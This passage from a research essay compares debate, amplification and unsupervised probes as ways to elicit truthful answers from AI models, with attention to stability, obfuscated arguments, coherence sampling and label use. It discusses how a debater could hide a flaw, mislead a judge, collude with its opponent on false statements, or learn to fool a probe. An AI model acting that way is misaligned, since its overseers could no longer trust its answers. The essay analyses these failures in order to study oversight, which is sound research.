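Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10. Suppose instead that 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. The conclusion fails only if at least ten of the 40 are wrong. If ten were chosen at random to be wrong, each of the 40 would have a 25% chance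 of being wrong and the conclusion would certainly fail, so ρ = 4.

An honest argument must be stable to win, but the protocol doesn't rely on stability to defeat dishonest arguments. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects it. This is safer than accepting a false claim, but it could exclude a good deal of mathematics, where one false step can ruin a proof. An earlier version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem that three of the authors found and corrected.

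The protocol can also require a lot of computation. To keep honesty rewarding, it makes rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, and over d levels it guarantees an honest Alice an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). For adding up a list exactly, ρ = 2, because an error in either half makes the total wrong. With a million numbers and 20 levels, the guaranteed payoff is 1/2²¹, or about one in two million. Bob must keep Alice's unfair gains below that. The bound on his computation grows with the inverse square of the permitted gain, which here is a factor of more than four trillion, so adding up the list directly would take far less computation.

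Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the method to need less computation when ρ is much smaller than q, the number of subclaims at each step. But the bound also contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten subclaims. This is an upper limit, and a trained model might need much less computation. The theorem shows that obfuscation can be overcome in principle, but it doesn't establish that the method is practical.

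Debate offers a test of training that the unsupervised methods lack. Alice's average payoff should be above a known threshold if training succeeds, and below it if she can win only with unsound arguments. Developers could measure this payoff from the debates without knowing the correct answers, provided that the human judgements are correct and training has found a stable outcome.

Experimental work on both methods is less developed than the theory. Most debate experiments have used language models as both debaters and judges, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the results as "some positive signs" that debate makes judgements more accurate on standard datasets. These datasets have reference answers, so the experiments do not test debate on the questions that motivate it. The 2018 experiments on decomposition replaced the person with a program.

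### What each approach takes from people

| | Unsupervised methods | Amplification | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People supply | the task's wording and any consistency rules | ways to split questions and combine answers, and answers to the smallest questions | verdicts on disputes |
| Main assumption | the truth fits the chosen properties better than its rivals do | a person with several copies of the model does better than one copy | refuting a lie is easier than telling one |
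| Main cost | no direct way to measure success | thousands of demonstrations, or many more for realistic tasks | training two strong debaters |
| Typical failure | the method finds another prominent or coherent feature | the question does not break into parts that people understand | the flaw is hidden or the judge is misled |

An unsupervised probe tries to read what a model already represents, whereas amplification and debate train a model to give answers that hold up under a procedure. Debate is better suited to training because its rules are designed for two sides that are both trying to win. A probe such as CCS has no protection against a model that learns to satisfy it.

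In the SmartVault example, a debater that knows about the fake diamond has a reason to reveal it, so the judge does not have to find the trick alone. But if the trick relies on physics that no person understands, the debater may be unable to prove it in steps that the judge can follow. A probe would not need to explain the physics, but no existing method can reliably pick out the model's belief from the other features that fit.

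### Debate as a search for coherence

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues group debate with ICM and call debate an exact instance of searching for coherent answers, meaning answers with a high joint probability. They treat a debate as two questions, "Why is P correct?" and "Why is P incorrect?". A model writes an argument for P, then one against P given the first, then a new argument for P given the second, and so on. This is Gibbs sampling with two questions, so in the long run it favours coherent pairs of arguments, more strongly when β is larger.

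The mathematics works if the two sides take turns. In the algorithm as printed, however, both speak at once, each replying to the other's argument from the previous round. The proponent's tenth argument answers the opponent's ninth, and the opponent's tenth answers the proponent's ninth. This creates two separate conversations, so the two current arguments become independent of each other over time. In the earlier sauce example, simultaneous updates with β = 1 would put mayonnaise on the burger and ketchup on the fries about 0.3 × 0.35 = 10.5% of the time, although almost nobody chooses that pair. Letting the second speaker see the first speaker's new argument would fix this.

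A larger problem is that this version of debate has no judge or payoff, and it ends with a pair of arguments without deciding whether P is true. In Irving and colleagues' game, Bob wins by making the judge reject Alice's argument, whereas in the sampler both sides move towards arguments that are probable together, so they share one objective.

Suppose P is "Bats are blind". In one pair of arguments, the proponent cites the saying "blind as a bat" and the opponent replies that it is only a saying. In another, the opponent describes an experiment that shows bats using their eyes. If a model gives the first pair a joint probability of 0.04 and the second 0.01, the sampler will visit the first pair four times as often as the second with β = 1, and 1,024 times as often with β = 5. A judge would learn much more from the second pair, and an opponent who wanted to win would describe the experiment.

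Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but rejected the idea because the debaters could then collude on consistent but false statements. Their game prevents this by making the debaters compete. So the claim by Qiu and colleagues is correct for one kind of exchange between models, and it may help explain why such exchanges sometimes improve accuracy. But the guarantees of the debate game do not carry over to these exchanges, because those guarantees depend on competition and on a judge who settles the last step.

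### Labels for training or for checking

Burns argues that the success of human feedback on questions people can judge is poor evidence about how it will do on questions they can't. This argument applies directly to debate and amplification. Burns told Christiano that he was mainly objecting to methods like these, which rely heavily on human feedback, and less to Christiano's more recent thinking on eliciting latent knowledge.

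Irving and colleagues gave a partial answer to this: researchers can hide information from the judge, as in the experiment with digits, and then check the verdicts against the hidden facts. In their words, this replaces "thinks better" with "knows more". The test is useful, but a judge could understand the missing pixels as soon as someone revealed them, whereas a judge who lacks a concept may never follow the argument. Burns's doubt therefore remains for questions that depend on ideas no person has.

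Christiano replied that developers should use whatever labels they have but be suspicious of any method that depends on them. He said he could not answer the practical question of whether to train a method on consistency and check it with labels, or train it on labels and check it with consistency.

Burns was unsure what the second option would look like. He thought that finding a probe consistent after training it on labels would not teach us much. He was right that passing the check shows little, since a probe for popular opinion would pass too. A failure can be very informative, though. Comparing the answers to statements and their negations would have exposed, without any labels, the early-layer Llama probes that failed on negated sentences. It would also have exposed the model that Calanzone and colleagues trained on facts and implications.

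Checking unsupervised methods against labels makes up for their main weakness, which is that nobody can otherwise tell whether they have worked. But labels on easy questions can't show whether a method has found the truth or the usual human answer, and labels become less useful as a check if developers use them too often. If someone tries 1,024 probes that guess at random on ten labelled true-or-false questions, we would expect one to get all ten right. Choosing that probe makes the labels a form of training data, and only new labels could show that its score was luck.

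Labels for easy questions are easy to collect and can help with training, although the mixed methods that Canavan and colleagues tried were not reliable. It is harder to find labels for questions on which experts know that most people are wrong. These are among the few labels that can distinguish truth from popular opinion, so they are worth saving for the final check, along with consistency checks that were not used in training.

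### Combining the approaches

Irving and colleagues suggested giving each debater access to the other's activations. They expected this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. An unsupervised probe could be one way to read those activations. If it showed that Alice doubted one of her own subclaims, Bob would know which one to challenge, and the judge could decide whether that subclaim was true without trusting the probe.

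The combination could also help with obfuscated arguments, where debate is weakest. Suppose Alice claims that x is prime when she knows it is not. A probe that correctly read her belief about this claim would expose the lie in one step, whereas in the original form of debate Bob would have to search through the intervals. The probe could not reveal which subclaim is false, because Alice does not know which interval contains a factor. This approach requires the probe to work when a debater has a reason to hide its beliefs, a situation that Burns excluded.

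Human judgement can also supply starting points for a search that would otherwise settle on the wrong answers. Mahbub and colleagues gave ICM four real survey answers for Nigeria, which served much the same purpose as the human answers for single items in the list example. Here, though, there is no proof that only one solution fits the fixed answers, because predicting one label from others is not a strict rule like addition. Several coherent solutions may remain even after a few answers are fixed.

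Debate and amplification might provide labels for testing unsupervised methods on questions that are too hard for one person but manageable with help. The most informative cases would be those where a probe and a debate disagreed, because at least one of them would have to be wrong. Agreement would be weaker evidence of truth if the judge shared a misconception with the model's training text.
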